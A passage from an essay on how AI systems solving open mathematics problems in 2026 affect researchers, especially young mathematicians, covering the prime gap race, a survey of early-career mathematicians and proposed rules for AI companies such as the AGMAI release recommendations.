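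A solution can also discourage people from working on similar problems. Noga Alon of Princeton University has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, but he has stopped trying now that AI solves them. He told Quanta Magazine that "there is no point anymore". But Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and does mathematics in his spare time, studies, simplifies and generalizes AI solutions, and says he is still having fun. According to Quanta, AI makes these puzzles easier for people with less training and less interesting for experts.

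A problem can become saturated without AI. Polymath8b stopped at a bound of 246 partly because it lacked computing power. Stadlmann could still return to the problem because Polymath had explained its methods in detail. This suggests that researchers can make further progress on a problem after a burst of computing if the participants write up what they found.

### Are good problems running out?

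Tao thinks that AI companies are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". A good problem has to be hard enough that known methods fail and easy enough that attempting it leads to progress. Mathematics has infinitely many open problems, but good ones can still run short, which Tao compared to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. For example, anyone can ask for the digit of $\pi$ in position $10^{10^{10}}$, but nobody would learn anything from the answer.

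To find a good open problem, a researcher needs a sense of which questions are slightly too hard for existing methods. Tao says that researchers have lost this sense in many areas because AI solves both easy and moderately hard problems. He accepts that some problems are still too hard for AI, but says that nobody knows where the boundary lies, because the technology changes quickly and companies do not publish their failures. Someone who picks a thesis topic today cannot tell whether a model will solve it next month.

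The prime gap record shows how possible progress on a problem can be used up. Stadlmann's proof used about a quarter of the range beyond 1/2 in which primes are known to be evenly spread, Axiom's used more than half, and OpenAI's used nearly all of it. Her preprint had made possible a series of improvements that might have occupied several people for years, but the two companies had made most of them three days later.

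The harder problem of extending that range remains. But trying to prove a major theorem about the distribution of primes is much riskier than trying to improve on 240, particularly for someone at the start of a career.

AI success rates are less alarming, since most of the problems attempted remained unsolved. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, and OpenAI's October release contained results on roughly a tenth of the problems it had tried. But these rates don't show how many of the fruitful problems remain, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month after OpenAI's release suggests that a problem's fame and difficulty do little to keep AI from solving it.

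Calegari objects that mathematics is more than its list of famous problems. Even if AI solved every problem in the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, he thinks it would be naive to say that it had "solved number theory", just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry. On this view, major solutions will keep leading to new questions, as they always have.

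AI might also help to find those questions. Sahai (2026) reports in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that the systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas that go well beyond calculations and routine arguments, so they could presumably suggest good problems too.

Mathematicians have some say in what counts as a good problem. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI might "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Chess has fixed rules and a fixed aim, while mathematicians can change the question. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants them to use this freedom. He complains that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, when they could decide for themselves what is interesting.

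These objections show that good problems can be replaced in principle, but Tao is concerned that AI could solve them faster than mathematicians find new ones. Mathematicians usually discover a good problem while working on an older one, and learn how deep it is by trying and failing to solve it. That process can take decades, while a model may solve the problem in days. AI could also speed up the search for problems, but companies currently get far more publicity from a famous solution than from a good question. On 5 September, Tao proposed that they compete to announce new insights instead.

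### Will researchers stop sharing their ideas?

If promising problems are scarce, people have a reason to keep them private. Tao warned that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort before the original project has reached its full potential. Secrecy would reverse centuries of open science. It would also slow the discovery of new problems, because mathematicians often find them by discussing each other's unfinished work.

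Tao's warning fits Buckmaster's account of the Navier–Stokes affair, in which OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing of Buckmaster's work with Alpöge. OpenAI disputes Buckmaster's allegations. theHigherGeometer contrasted the reported behaviour with an older custom among mathematicians, under which a professor who hears that a colleague's student is working on a problem has a reason to leave it alone, even if the professor could solve it faster.

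In the prime gap case, the rumour passed from a company to Stadlmann rather than the other way round. Axiom worked from her public preprint, so it didn't need a rumour.

If Stadlmann had kept her method private, Axiom could not have used it to reach 212. But OpenAI would still have announced 186, and her bound of 240 would never have been the record. A researcher in her position now has an incentive to publish finished theorems quickly and say little about methods that could lead further. The mathematician of 2010 in Tao's alternative history also hides a method.

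Public lists of problems carry a similar risk. Bloom started his website in 2023 to keep track of Erdős's problems, and it grew into a lively community where hobbyists worked with professionals. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University told Quanta that the problems had previously been scattered over more than a thousand papers, and that the site also gave AI companies a ready-made benchmark.

Some mathematicians have nevertheless become more open since September. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, announced a public collection of open problems in applied mathematics on 2 October, with precise statements, motivation and references. Anyone can propose a proof, and the organizers particularly want to involve students. The project was partly a response to the debate on Tao's blog. It is weak evidence against a general retreat into secrecy, because a researcher gives up less by publishing a list of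 questions than by revealing a promising way to answer one.

### Erdős problem 1026

Tao thinks AI can be used without these effects. He predicted in 2014 that computers would one day check mathematicians' papers, and by 2024 he was the most prominent advocate of machine-assisted mathematics. In March 2026 he judged that AI now saved more time than it wasted. His example of good use is Erdős problem 1026, which people and AI systems solved together in December 2025.

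Erdős's wording was vague, so the contributors to Bloom's website first had to work out what he had meant. In the version they settled on, one writes down different positive numbers in any order and picks out some that only rise or only fall from left to right. The problem is to find the largest share of the total that one can always get this way. For $k^2$ numbers, that share is $1/k$. For example, the four numbers 2, 1, 4, 3 total 10, and the rising pair 2 and 4 gives 6, more than the guaranteed half.

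People computed small cases and guessed this formula. Aristotle, an AI system from the start-up Harmonic, then proved it in Lean. Others found a second proof and related work in the literature, and Tao used another AI system to look for the answer when the number of terms is not a square. The participants also found an unexpected link to an old question about packing squares into a larger square.

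According to 梦晨, Tao criticizes companies that make no effort to understand their results, do not work with experts in the field and do not submit papers for peer review. In 2025, when AI could not yet solve whole problems by itself, he thought such benchmark hunting was fairly harmless. In his October 2026 lecture, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) describes an alternative future in which AI helps to sustain the mathematical community and the understanding that applications depend on.

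The criticism fits OpenAI, which apparently did not consult Stadlmann, better than it fits Axiom, whose authors include number theorists.

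## Problems on which young mathematicians learn their trade

If good open problems become scarce, as Tao fears, beginners will notice first, because they learn research by solving the easier ones. A doctoral student typically spends years on a few problems that a supervisor helped to choose. We can call a good one an apprenticeship problem. It is open, so a solution is worth publishing, and close enough to known methods that a beginner has a fair chance of solving it. Solving it also teaches a technique the student can use again.

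Prime gaps supply examples of problems that fail one of these conditions.

| Kind of problem | Example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Show that {0, 2, 6} is admissible | Anyone who knows the definition can do it, so there is nothing to publish |
| Famous conjecture | Prove that there are infinitely many twin primes | No known method gives a beginner a fair chance |
| Routine improvement | Find a slightly narrower tuple with 3,500,000 members | It lowers a bound but teaches little |

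### What people learned from prime gaps

Stadlmann's doctoral research is a good example of a problem that trains a young mathematician. Polymath had explained its estimates for smooth moduli in detail, which gave her a clear starting point. Her improvement was small, and few people outside the field would have noticed it. But she had to work through a long proof and change one step without invalidating the others, a skill she needed again for the proof of 240.

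Stadlmann's two years on the bound of 240 also produced general theorems and a fast way to integrate in 49 variables, and she can still use both. She kept most of what she had learned, but the companies took away her chance to publish the next few bounds herself, and with it much of the project's value for her career.

Polymath8 let newcomers start with easier parts of the problem. Searching for narrow tuples requires only an understanding of remainders, and anyone who found one could see at once how it changed the bound. They then had to learn some sieve theory to understand why the tuple's size mattered. In the project's retrospective, an undergraduate who had followed the record compared it to a spectator sport and valued the rare view of professionals at work. Maynard had just finished his doctorate when he joined the second phase. The papers appeared under a collective name, which makes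 it harder for junior participants to show their individual contributions in job applications.

### How AI could remove this step

Beginners have a fair chance of solving problems close to known methods, but so do AI systems. In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) compared AI to an early graduate student who is good at searching the literature, formalizing proofs and drafting papers. By October the systems could do much more than that. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that a model could produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Both work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where they help to run PRIMES, a research programme for school students.

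One case, from a part of number theory close to prime gaps, concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Lichtman proved a conjecture of Erdős about such sets as a doctoral student at Oxford. In spring 2026 Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a related problem that had been open for 60 years. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the model found a proof of less than a page by a route that specialists had not tried. A student who had chosen the problem for a thesis would have needed a new one. Lichtman called the proof a "Book Proof", Erdős's highest praise.

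Such successes do not show that AI can solve most thesis problems. But its success rate on them could be much higher than OpenAI's October rate of about 9%, because thesis problems are less famous and probably easier than the problems OpenAI attempted.

Supervisors also can't reserve a problem for a student. The custom of leaving a problem to a colleague's student only works if everyone who could solve it knows about the student and respects the custom. Price did not need to know any specialists, and a company that tries 4,000 problems is unlikely to ask who is working on each.

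The risk of being overtaken grows with the length of a project. If someone with an AI system had a 2% chance each month of solving the student's problem, an invented figure, the risk would be about 6% over three months and about 38% over two years. With a monthly chance of 5%, the two-year risk would be about 71%. Students therefore have a reason to prefer short projects, although a problem like Stadlmann's takes years because there is a lot to learn.

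If a company solves a problem that a student has worked on for two years, the student keeps the skills but may lose the paper, and better hiring rules could help with that. A student who publishes a proof that a model wrote may not acquire those skills, and needs a different kind of training.

### A survey of 268 young mathematicians

The best evidence on how beginners reacted is *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey published on 29 October 2026 by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT. According to a Chinese news report, DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), they had planned a small questionnaire for their own department to prepare a letter about AI. The questionnaire spread much further, and 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions answered anonymously.

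The central question was whether respondents had become more or less likely "over the last couple of months" to continue in academic mathematics after their current PhD or postdoc. The comparison began in mid-July (Romero, 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*). About 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to continue.

| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% | 9% |
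| Chance of getting a tenure-track job | 76% | 7% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |

Many young mathematicians used AI without enjoying it. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 85% of the survey respondents who described their use of AI searched the literature with it, 54% used it to prove specific results, and 13% had generated complete proofs. But 55% disliked using it for research, and 31% liked it. DeepTech reports that about 17% of the respondents paid 200 dollars a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, often because they feared falling behind.

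Romero reports that 86 respondents to the survey would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on, and 6 would be "very happy".

Participation was voluntary, most respondents were in the United States, and Brandenberger and colleagues say that the sample is not representative. Worried people were probably more likely to answer and to pass the questionnaire on, but this bias would have to be large to explain the main result. If people whose chances had fallen were three times as likely to answer as people whose chances had risen, correcting for this would still leave the first group more than twice as large as the second.

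The main question also measures only the direction of a change, so a student whose estimate fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one whose estimate fell from 90% to 10%. The question does not mention AI either. Most people answering a questionnaire about AI would have had it in mind, but some may have been thinking of the cuts in federal funding that had been shrinking American graduate programmes since 2025.

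Those who expect to leave may also not do so. Radar Digital reports that 81% of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to, and 56% were undecided. Nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers on 6 October, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The survey covers a period that includes the prime gap announcements, OpenAI's ten results in August and the Navier–Stokes dispute, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

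In early August, a reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and was surprised by how many were optimistic. Mathematicians may have become more pessimistic in the following weeks, but this group is too different from the later one to compare directly.

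In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026), a mathematician at the University of Bristol, asks people to describe their economic position along with their views, and publishes the answers. He doesn't present it as a rigorous survey, but it could help show how much job security affects people's opinions of AI.

### What students and supervisors report

Written answers to the MIT survey illustrate the difficulty of reserving questions. One research group explained a problem it had been working on for months to a visitor, and they agreed to solve it together without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed the group leader a complete AI-generated proof. Another respondent said AI announcements had made several of their collaborators' papers in progress unpublishable. DeepTech reports that some people now avoid discussing their work at conferences or listing future directions at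 the end of a paper. Such lists are one place where new students look for problems.

Supervision has changed too. Some students took questions to their supervisors, who told them to ask AI instead. Professors gave others AI-generated proofs to check. Checking a proof can teach a student something, but the student doesn't choose the problem, which comes from the professor, or find the method, which comes from the model.

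Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), a doctoral student's anonymous post on a blog about AI and mathematics, gives the fullest account of the loss. The student loves spending weeks on a lemma, failing, going for a walk and trying again. The student has decided to leave academia after the doctorate, but says this is not because of job security or AI's superior ability. The student thinks established mathematicians who welcome relief from technical work have forgotten that this work gave them their judgement, and that they can direct an AI system well because they spent years doing what it now does for them.

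Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a number theorist at the University of Connecticut, answered in *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026). He had said in a video that it would be "paradoxical" to avoid a field during a scientific revolution, and suspected that the student was objecting to him. He accepts many of the student's concerns and shared the post with his own students, but argues that people who see the field heading for disaster should stay and help to change its direction. This gives someone with a permanent job a good reason to act, but it is a weaker reason for students to stay, since they have little power over hiring and may not have a job in three years.

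Other supervisors are reassuring students without promising much. Lozano-Robledo (2026) wrote *What should we tell our students?* after an undergraduate asked him for guidance. His advice, in short, is "Keep calm and carry on studying math", and he stressed that students are making decisions now. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, says that doctoral students are hearing from social media, their peers and some famous professors that they should quit. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue with Thomas Koberda, he argues that people will still be paid to do mathematics. Madore (2026), in *Letter to a worried student*, tells the student that he can't promise anything and that the community, himself included, is extremely concerned.

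In *Letter to young mathematicians*, the most optimistic of the letters, Slijepcevic (2026) calls the change "creative destruction" and thinks mathematicians are more needed than ever. He is a professor in Zagreb and also runs a company, so his career depends less on academic posts than a beginner's would.

A mathematician whose work is overtaken may still be able to publish. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes a team's work on the Monster group, a famous and enormous algebraic object. Someone outside the team used an OpenAI model and a computing cluster to finish in 43 hours a calculation whose method would have taken the team months to develop. He then invited the team to write a joint paper. A similar invitation would protect a student's publication, but only if the faster person knew about the student and chose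 to be generous.

### Can students learn from solved problems?

Students have long learned by working through solved problems, and a published AI proof does not stop them from looking for their own. A supervisor could ask a student to prove that triple dense divisibility follows from separate conditions on $D$ and $E$, without showing them OpenAI's short proof. The student would still have to work out how to split $p^3$ between the two divisors.

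But exercises differ from research, because students know that a solution exists and that nobody needs another one. The anonymous student doubts that people will struggle for months on something a model can do immediately. Long experience shows that solved problems teach technique, but there is much less evidence that they can replace several years of work on an open question.

Making an AI proof understandable is closer to research. De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. On their view, a problem with only a logical proof is still partly unsolved, so a student who supplies an explanation contributes something new. After the Riemann hypothesis announcement, mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a human-readable guide to the proof.

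More than half of the MIT survey's respondents would rather leave than spend their careers only digesting and explaining AI proofs, according to DeepTech. Respondents also ranked deep understanding and beauty above solving problems as reasons for choosing mathematics. These two answers are compatible if the understanding they want comes from finding a proof. One respondent compared an AI proof to a sound bridge between two mountain peaks, which you can cross safely but without learning why it had to be there, because you never climbed through the valley.

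Some mathematicians would nevertheless choose this work. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026), a doctoral student at Bonn who opposes the use of such models, wants to redefine a mathematician as someone who advances human understanding, and to change how people earn credit to match.

### AI as a tutor

AI could also help students learn techniques faster and attempt problems that used to be out of reach. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, Etingof (2026) advises beginners to "make the most of AI in order to know more mathematics". A student interested in prime gaps could ask a model to explain a step of Stadlmann's proof as many times as needed, with small numerical examples, without worrying about a supervisor's patience.

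This reply has experimental support, but only at lower levels. FutureEd reports that carefully designed AI tutors improved achievement in controlled experiments by asking questions and withholding the answer until students had reasoned their way through. Such a tutor should increase the time students spend on a problem, but data from ALEKS, an online learning system, show the opposite in ordinary use. None of this tests whether AI can teach someone to do research, where the tutor may not know the answer either.

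The benefits also depend on access and experience. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (March 2026), seewoo5, a doctoral student who works partly in number theory, advised people who could not afford the best models to ask someone with a subscription to run their questions. *The Mathematician Leads* (2026) points out that younger mathematicians may be more easily misled when a model confidently suggests a different direction. Experts can recognise a poor suggestion because of past failures that beginners have not yet had.

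### Formalization and new questions

Formalizing a major proof teaches a student exactly what each step requires, and at least one young mathematician has already trained this way. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, an exchange student in Lausanne, met Maryna Viazovska, who had won a Fields Medal for her work on sphere packing. They began a project to formalize her proof for eight dimensions in Lean. The project became the basis of Hariharan's master's thesis, and he went on to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

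AI has since taken over much of this work too. In Axiom Math's project on the bound of 246, people wrote the blueprint and AI wrote the Lean proofs. A student can still learn a lot from writing a blueprint, but one who trains mainly to write Lean code will probably face the same competition from AI as one who trains to prove small theorems.

Asking new questions looked safer from AI in May 2026, when François Charton of Axiom Math told Physics World that building theories was "completely out of reach" for AI. He expected it to stay that way for some time. But Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) argues that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed. Even if people keep the task of asking new questions, it is hard for beginners to start there, because judging a new question takes experience with older ones.

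Etingof and Gerovitch suggest research labs in which students and experienced mathematicians think together and use AI, checking its output. Beginners could then watch experts judge a question, as they could in Polymath8. The labs are still a proposal, and there are no results to show how well they would train people.

### Hiring, advice and money

The obvious way to help students who have learned the skills but lost the chance to publish a result is to stop treating papers as the main evidence of ability. Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion, mentoring and collaborative work, and graduate programmes to use oral examinations more. A candidate in Stadlmann's position could then show what she understands even if a company holds the record. However, committees would need more time for each candidate, and confident speakers might gain an unfair advantage.

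A more radical proposal is to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotion decisions. Windows on Theory attributes it to Weinreich and raises the question of whether an AI-free paper could cite results that used AI. Stadlmann's proof of the bound of 240 would count as AI-free, but it's unclear whether a later human proof that used OpenAI's conditions on dense divisibility would.

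In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) asks senior mathematicians to protect students' and postdocs' ideas and recognize their contributions. On 13 November, the German Mathematical Society called for better conditions for young researchers. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann said that until the end of August hiring had depended mainly on who proved a theorem first, and that clear explanation, community building and new directions should now count for more.

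So far these are mostly appeals. More than half of the MIT survey's respondents rated their department's response to AI inadequate, and DeepTech reports that most departments still have no clear rules on how much AI a paper may use or how committees should assess such work. Reform could come too late for current students, since many will apply for jobs before universities agree on new criteria.

One survey respondent said a university can either pay 40,000 dollars a year for a postdoc or give a professor 2,000 dollars' worth of AI computing. But postdocs teach, and they later become the professors who direct such systems. Etingof and Gerovitch also expect the demand for teaching, and endowments that donors restricted to mathematics, to provide some protection against this financial pressure.

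Little of the new funding pays for jobs. In mid-October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a 15-million-dollar programme for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing standards, along with access to models. In November OpenAI extended free access to up to 200,000 researchers. A commenter on Tao's blog calculated that the 15 million dollars would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and complained that most of it would go to checking AI results and learning to use the tools.

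## Rules proposed for AI companies that work on open problems

Hiring committees can change how they judge young mathematicians, but they cannot stop a company from solving a student's problem first, so in 2026 mathematicians also proposed rules for the companies. Most of these rules concern how a company announces a result. In the week of 31 August to 3 September, they would mainly have changed what Stadlmann knew and when. Two stricter proposals would keep some problems away from AI systems. These might at least have delayed OpenAI's bound of 186, but they are the hardest to enforce.

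### The Leiden Declaration

The first major document was the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which appeared three months before the prime gap race. A working group of 16 wrote it after about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

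Most of its advice is for mathematicians, who should disclose which tools they used, search for the sources of ideas that an AI system gives without a citation, and take responsibility for correctness. Professional societies should insist on peer review, because companies use press releases and blog posts to publicize results "on market timelines". Companies that work with mathematicians should meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of each other. Alper and colleagues concede that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions.

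Alper and colleagues recommend that credit and responsibility stay with humans, but OpenAI's paper on the bound of 186 credits GPT-6 Astra and names no human author. A named author would have given Stadlmann someone to write to. Naming one would not have slowed the race for stronger bounds, since Axiom Math's paper had human authors and still improved on her bound.

Jim Portegies, who convened the working group, also complained that companies keep important details private. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

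### How far the medallists' declaration fits the prime gap race

The declaration by 25 Fields medallists came out on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao wrote that it grew out of discussions among the signatories over the previous week, so the prime gap race was recent when they began. Maynard and Pierre Deligne also signed it. OpenAI's Lean proof of the bound of 186 assumes Deligne's theorems.

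The text's main claim is that companies harm mathematics by using problems as benchmarks, because a solution is only a means to understanding. The text mentions neither prime gaps nor Navier–Stokes, but the claim applies to both episodes. So does the complaint that companies rush to announce solutions, since OpenAI released its proof of 186 before finishing its own checks.

Other passages fit Navier–Stokes better than the prime gap record. The medallists write about famous problems that serve as landmarks and solutions that make headlines outside mathematics, whereas a bound of 186 leaves the twin prime conjecture open. The medallists also raise "severe attribution and plagiarism questions", which fit Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI better than the prime gap papers, both of which credited Stadlmann.

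The declaration leaves out much of what made Stadlmann's case painful, including whether a company should warn a rival or hold back a result for a product launch. It proposes no specific rules. The signatories ask mathematicians, companies and society to address the problem urgently, and Tao regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had done.

Martin Hairer, one of its signatories, reports in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by 22 September, and that it prompted OpenAI to approach mathematicians about advice.

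### The advisory group

OpenAI wanted an external advisory board, but the mathematicians it approached set up an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members include Hairer, the physicist Edward Witten and Timothy Gowers, who started the Polymath projects.

In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, OpenAI announced that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group's urgent first task was to advise the company on how to release the results. AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. On 29 September it published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026).

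Hairer admits that companies can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. But he argues that mathematicians who refuse to tell companies how to do better have little right to complain afterwards. Jerome Buzzi, unconvinced, commented under Hairer's post that a company with any interest in academic standards could have hired mathematicians to teach it, and that mathematicians would do better to organize themselves.

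### Problems off limits to automated solvers

According to 梦晨, Tao said in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026 that it might be necessary to declare certain classes of problems off limits to automated solvers, so that those problems can keep training people and producing new ideas. He accepted that this would be hard to enforce when powerful tools are widely available, but said social pressure does a fairly good job of stopping people from spoiling films and books.

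If prime gaps had been on such a list and OpenAI had respected it, there would have been no bound of 186 and no rumour in August, and Stadlmann could have kept working towards her stronger result. But once she had published, Axiom's mathematicians could still have reached 212 with their computing cluster. A ban would have to distinguish a program that searches for good parameters from one that looks for a proof, but AI systems increasingly do both.

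The comparison with spoilers is also imperfect, because someone who reveals the end of a film gains very little, while a company that solves a famous problem gains worldwide publicity. Social pressure would therefore have to be much stronger than it is against spoilers. Someone would also have to choose the problems and decide when to release them, and specialists might be tempted to reserve the ones they were working on.

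### Rewarding analysis and insight

Under a milder rule, anyone could attempt any problem, but some would be labeled "analysis-required". An answer to one of these would earn little credit until someone explained why it is true and which ideas were new. Journals, prize committees and people who keep lists of open problems could adopt the label without any company's consent.

All three prime gap papers would probably have passed, since each explains its new ideas. The label would have mattered more for the announcements, which were mostly about the numbers. A reader who looked for the analysis would have learned that the bound of 212 depended on Stadlmann's new method and the bound of 186 did not.

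The rule would do little, however, when a company's answer is correct. If a company posts an unexplained proof of a bound of 186, nobody can publish 240 as the record any more, whatever label the proof is given. AI systems can also produce pages of plausible analysis, so somebody would still have to judge whether the analysis explains anything.

On 5 September, Tao suggested that companies compete instead to be the first with a new insight. By that measure, Stadlmann might have won, with OpenAI close behind for a different idea. But companies would still be racing, and the winner would be much harder to judge. Lean can check that 186 is a valid bound, but not whether an idea is new or useful, so companies might start to announce every small trick as a breakthrough.

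### Contacting people already at work on a problem

Another possible rule would require a company to contact anyone it knows is working on a problem before publishing a solution. AGMAI's rules for the initial release do not include this, although it would have helped Stadlmann most directly. An early message from OpenAI would have let her plan around the number 186 instead of a rumour.

Anthropic did something similar that week when it announced, on 4 September, the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort to produce one since 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company shared the proof with him, and the announcement quotes him calling it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". Buzzard's project still lost the chance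 to finish first, but he did not have to learn about the proof from social media.

Contacting researchers is risky before the company has finished its own proof. A researcher who replies may reveal an unpublished idea, and the company might use it, or the researcher might later suspect that it had. The safest time to write is therefore after the proof is complete and before it is public. Waiting until then also keeps the work manageable. OpenAI could have sent fewer than 750 messages to reach two experts about each of the 372 solutions in its October release.

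The company would still miss people who keep their work secret. Tao fears that more researchers will do this, and if he is right, such a rule will protect fewer of them each year.

### Attribution and a proper write-up

AGMAI's release rules depend on whether any human understands the proof. If someone does, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody does, the company has to do more:

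- search the literature and cite whoever first introduced each idea, even if the model found it independently
- rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements
- deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- provide a Lean proof where possible
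- explain how the AI came to work on the problem

OpenAI's paper on the bound of 186 already credited Stadlmann, so better attribution would have changed little. But an independent repository would have recorded when the paper arrived, so nobody would have to rely on the date OpenAI chose, 30 August. An account of how the problem was selected could have shown whether the company knew about Stadlmann's project when it began, which is still unclear.

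AGMAI also wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible and not to use them as marketing. If OpenAI had its bound by 22 August, this rule would have barred it from waiting for the launch of Astra. But prompt publication would have hurt Stadlmann in another way, because 240 would then never have been the record.

Speed also conflicts with quality. If a company spends a month on citations and exposition, a competitor may publish a worse paper first. AGMAI answers that AI models can do much of the rewriting quickly. It admits that the models may not reach the standard expected of mathematicians, but says this does not excuse a company from trying.

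### Reporting failed attempts

When a company releases many results at once, AGMAI wants it to say how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve, and how it chose them. For the ten results of August, this would have provided an official figure in place of the rumour about 500 problems. For a single result, AGMAI wants the company to explain only how the AI came to be used on that problem, so OpenAI could have published its bound of 186 without reporting any failures.

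A company can also easily change its success rate by choosing which problems to try. If OpenAI had tried another 1,000 hopeless problems in October, its rate would have fallen from about 9% to about 7% with the same model and proofs. The full list of attempted problems would be more useful to researchers than the percentage, but AGMAI does not ask for it. A company might object that such a list would show competitors where its models are weak.

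### Keeping open problems away from internal models

AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. This is its strictest request, and its other recommendations are for companies that run such tests anyway.

This would have ruled out Su's work on prime gaps, which used an internal version of the model. Stadlmann would have heard no rumour in August, and from 3 September she could have used Astra herself. But the rule might not have protected her for long. The manuscript with the bound of 182, which names Astra as its author, is dated one day after the launch. It could draw on OpenAI's paper, and without that paper the same step might have taken weeks. The rule would not have affected Hanxin Zhang's proof of the bound of 240, which came from an older OpenAI model.

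The rule would thus have given everyone the same starting point, but it would not have kept the problem open. An equal start still has some value for a researcher with a long project, because being overtaken by people with the same tool is closer to ordinary bad luck than being overtaken by a company with a tool nobody else can use.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with the October results, replied that the company must keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but open problems are a good test of a model because the solutions cannot be in its training data. Mathematicians could instead supply problems they have recently solved but not yet published, although they could hardly supply thousands.

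### What OpenAI did on 6 October

OpenAI's release of 6 October was the first large test of AGMAI's recommendations, which the company said it had drawn on. The table compares the recommendations with what OpenAI published, using the company's announcement and the count by Leech and colleagues.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing open problems on internal models | OpenAI said it would continue |
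| Use a repository no AI company controls | Its own GitHub repository, while it looked for alternatives |
| Publish prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | For ten results |
| Report time and cost | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, on average |
| Provide Lean proofs where possible | Complete proofs for 42% of the results |
| Report failed attempts | About 4,000 problems tried |
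| Support human understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI followed the advice most closely where it cost little. It also promised better citations and exposition, but only for future releases.

Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Publishing the prompts should therefore have been easy. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, the total would be $400,000 to $4 million.

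By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues considered this normal for research mathematics. They were more concerned that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

Huiberts judged the papers by the usual standards for a journal submission and would have rejected them. She complained of serious errors, missing attribution and code, and results split across too many papers. She also said that some ChatGPT users had already found some of the same results and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published its own versions. In her view, a supplier of scientific software should not scoop its customers, a point that bears on Stadlmann's case.

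The Association for Human Mathematics went further in a statement of 7 October, calling the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026). It accused the company of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring AGMAI's central request.

That criticism is fair about the testing. OpenAI cited AGMAI's recommendations in the announcement that defended further tests, but did not mention that the group had asked it to stop. However, many results already existed by 21 September, and publishing them followed AGMAI's first principle, that companies should release significant results as soon as possible. Much of the presentation did not follow the group's advice.

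### Practice at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Axiom Math

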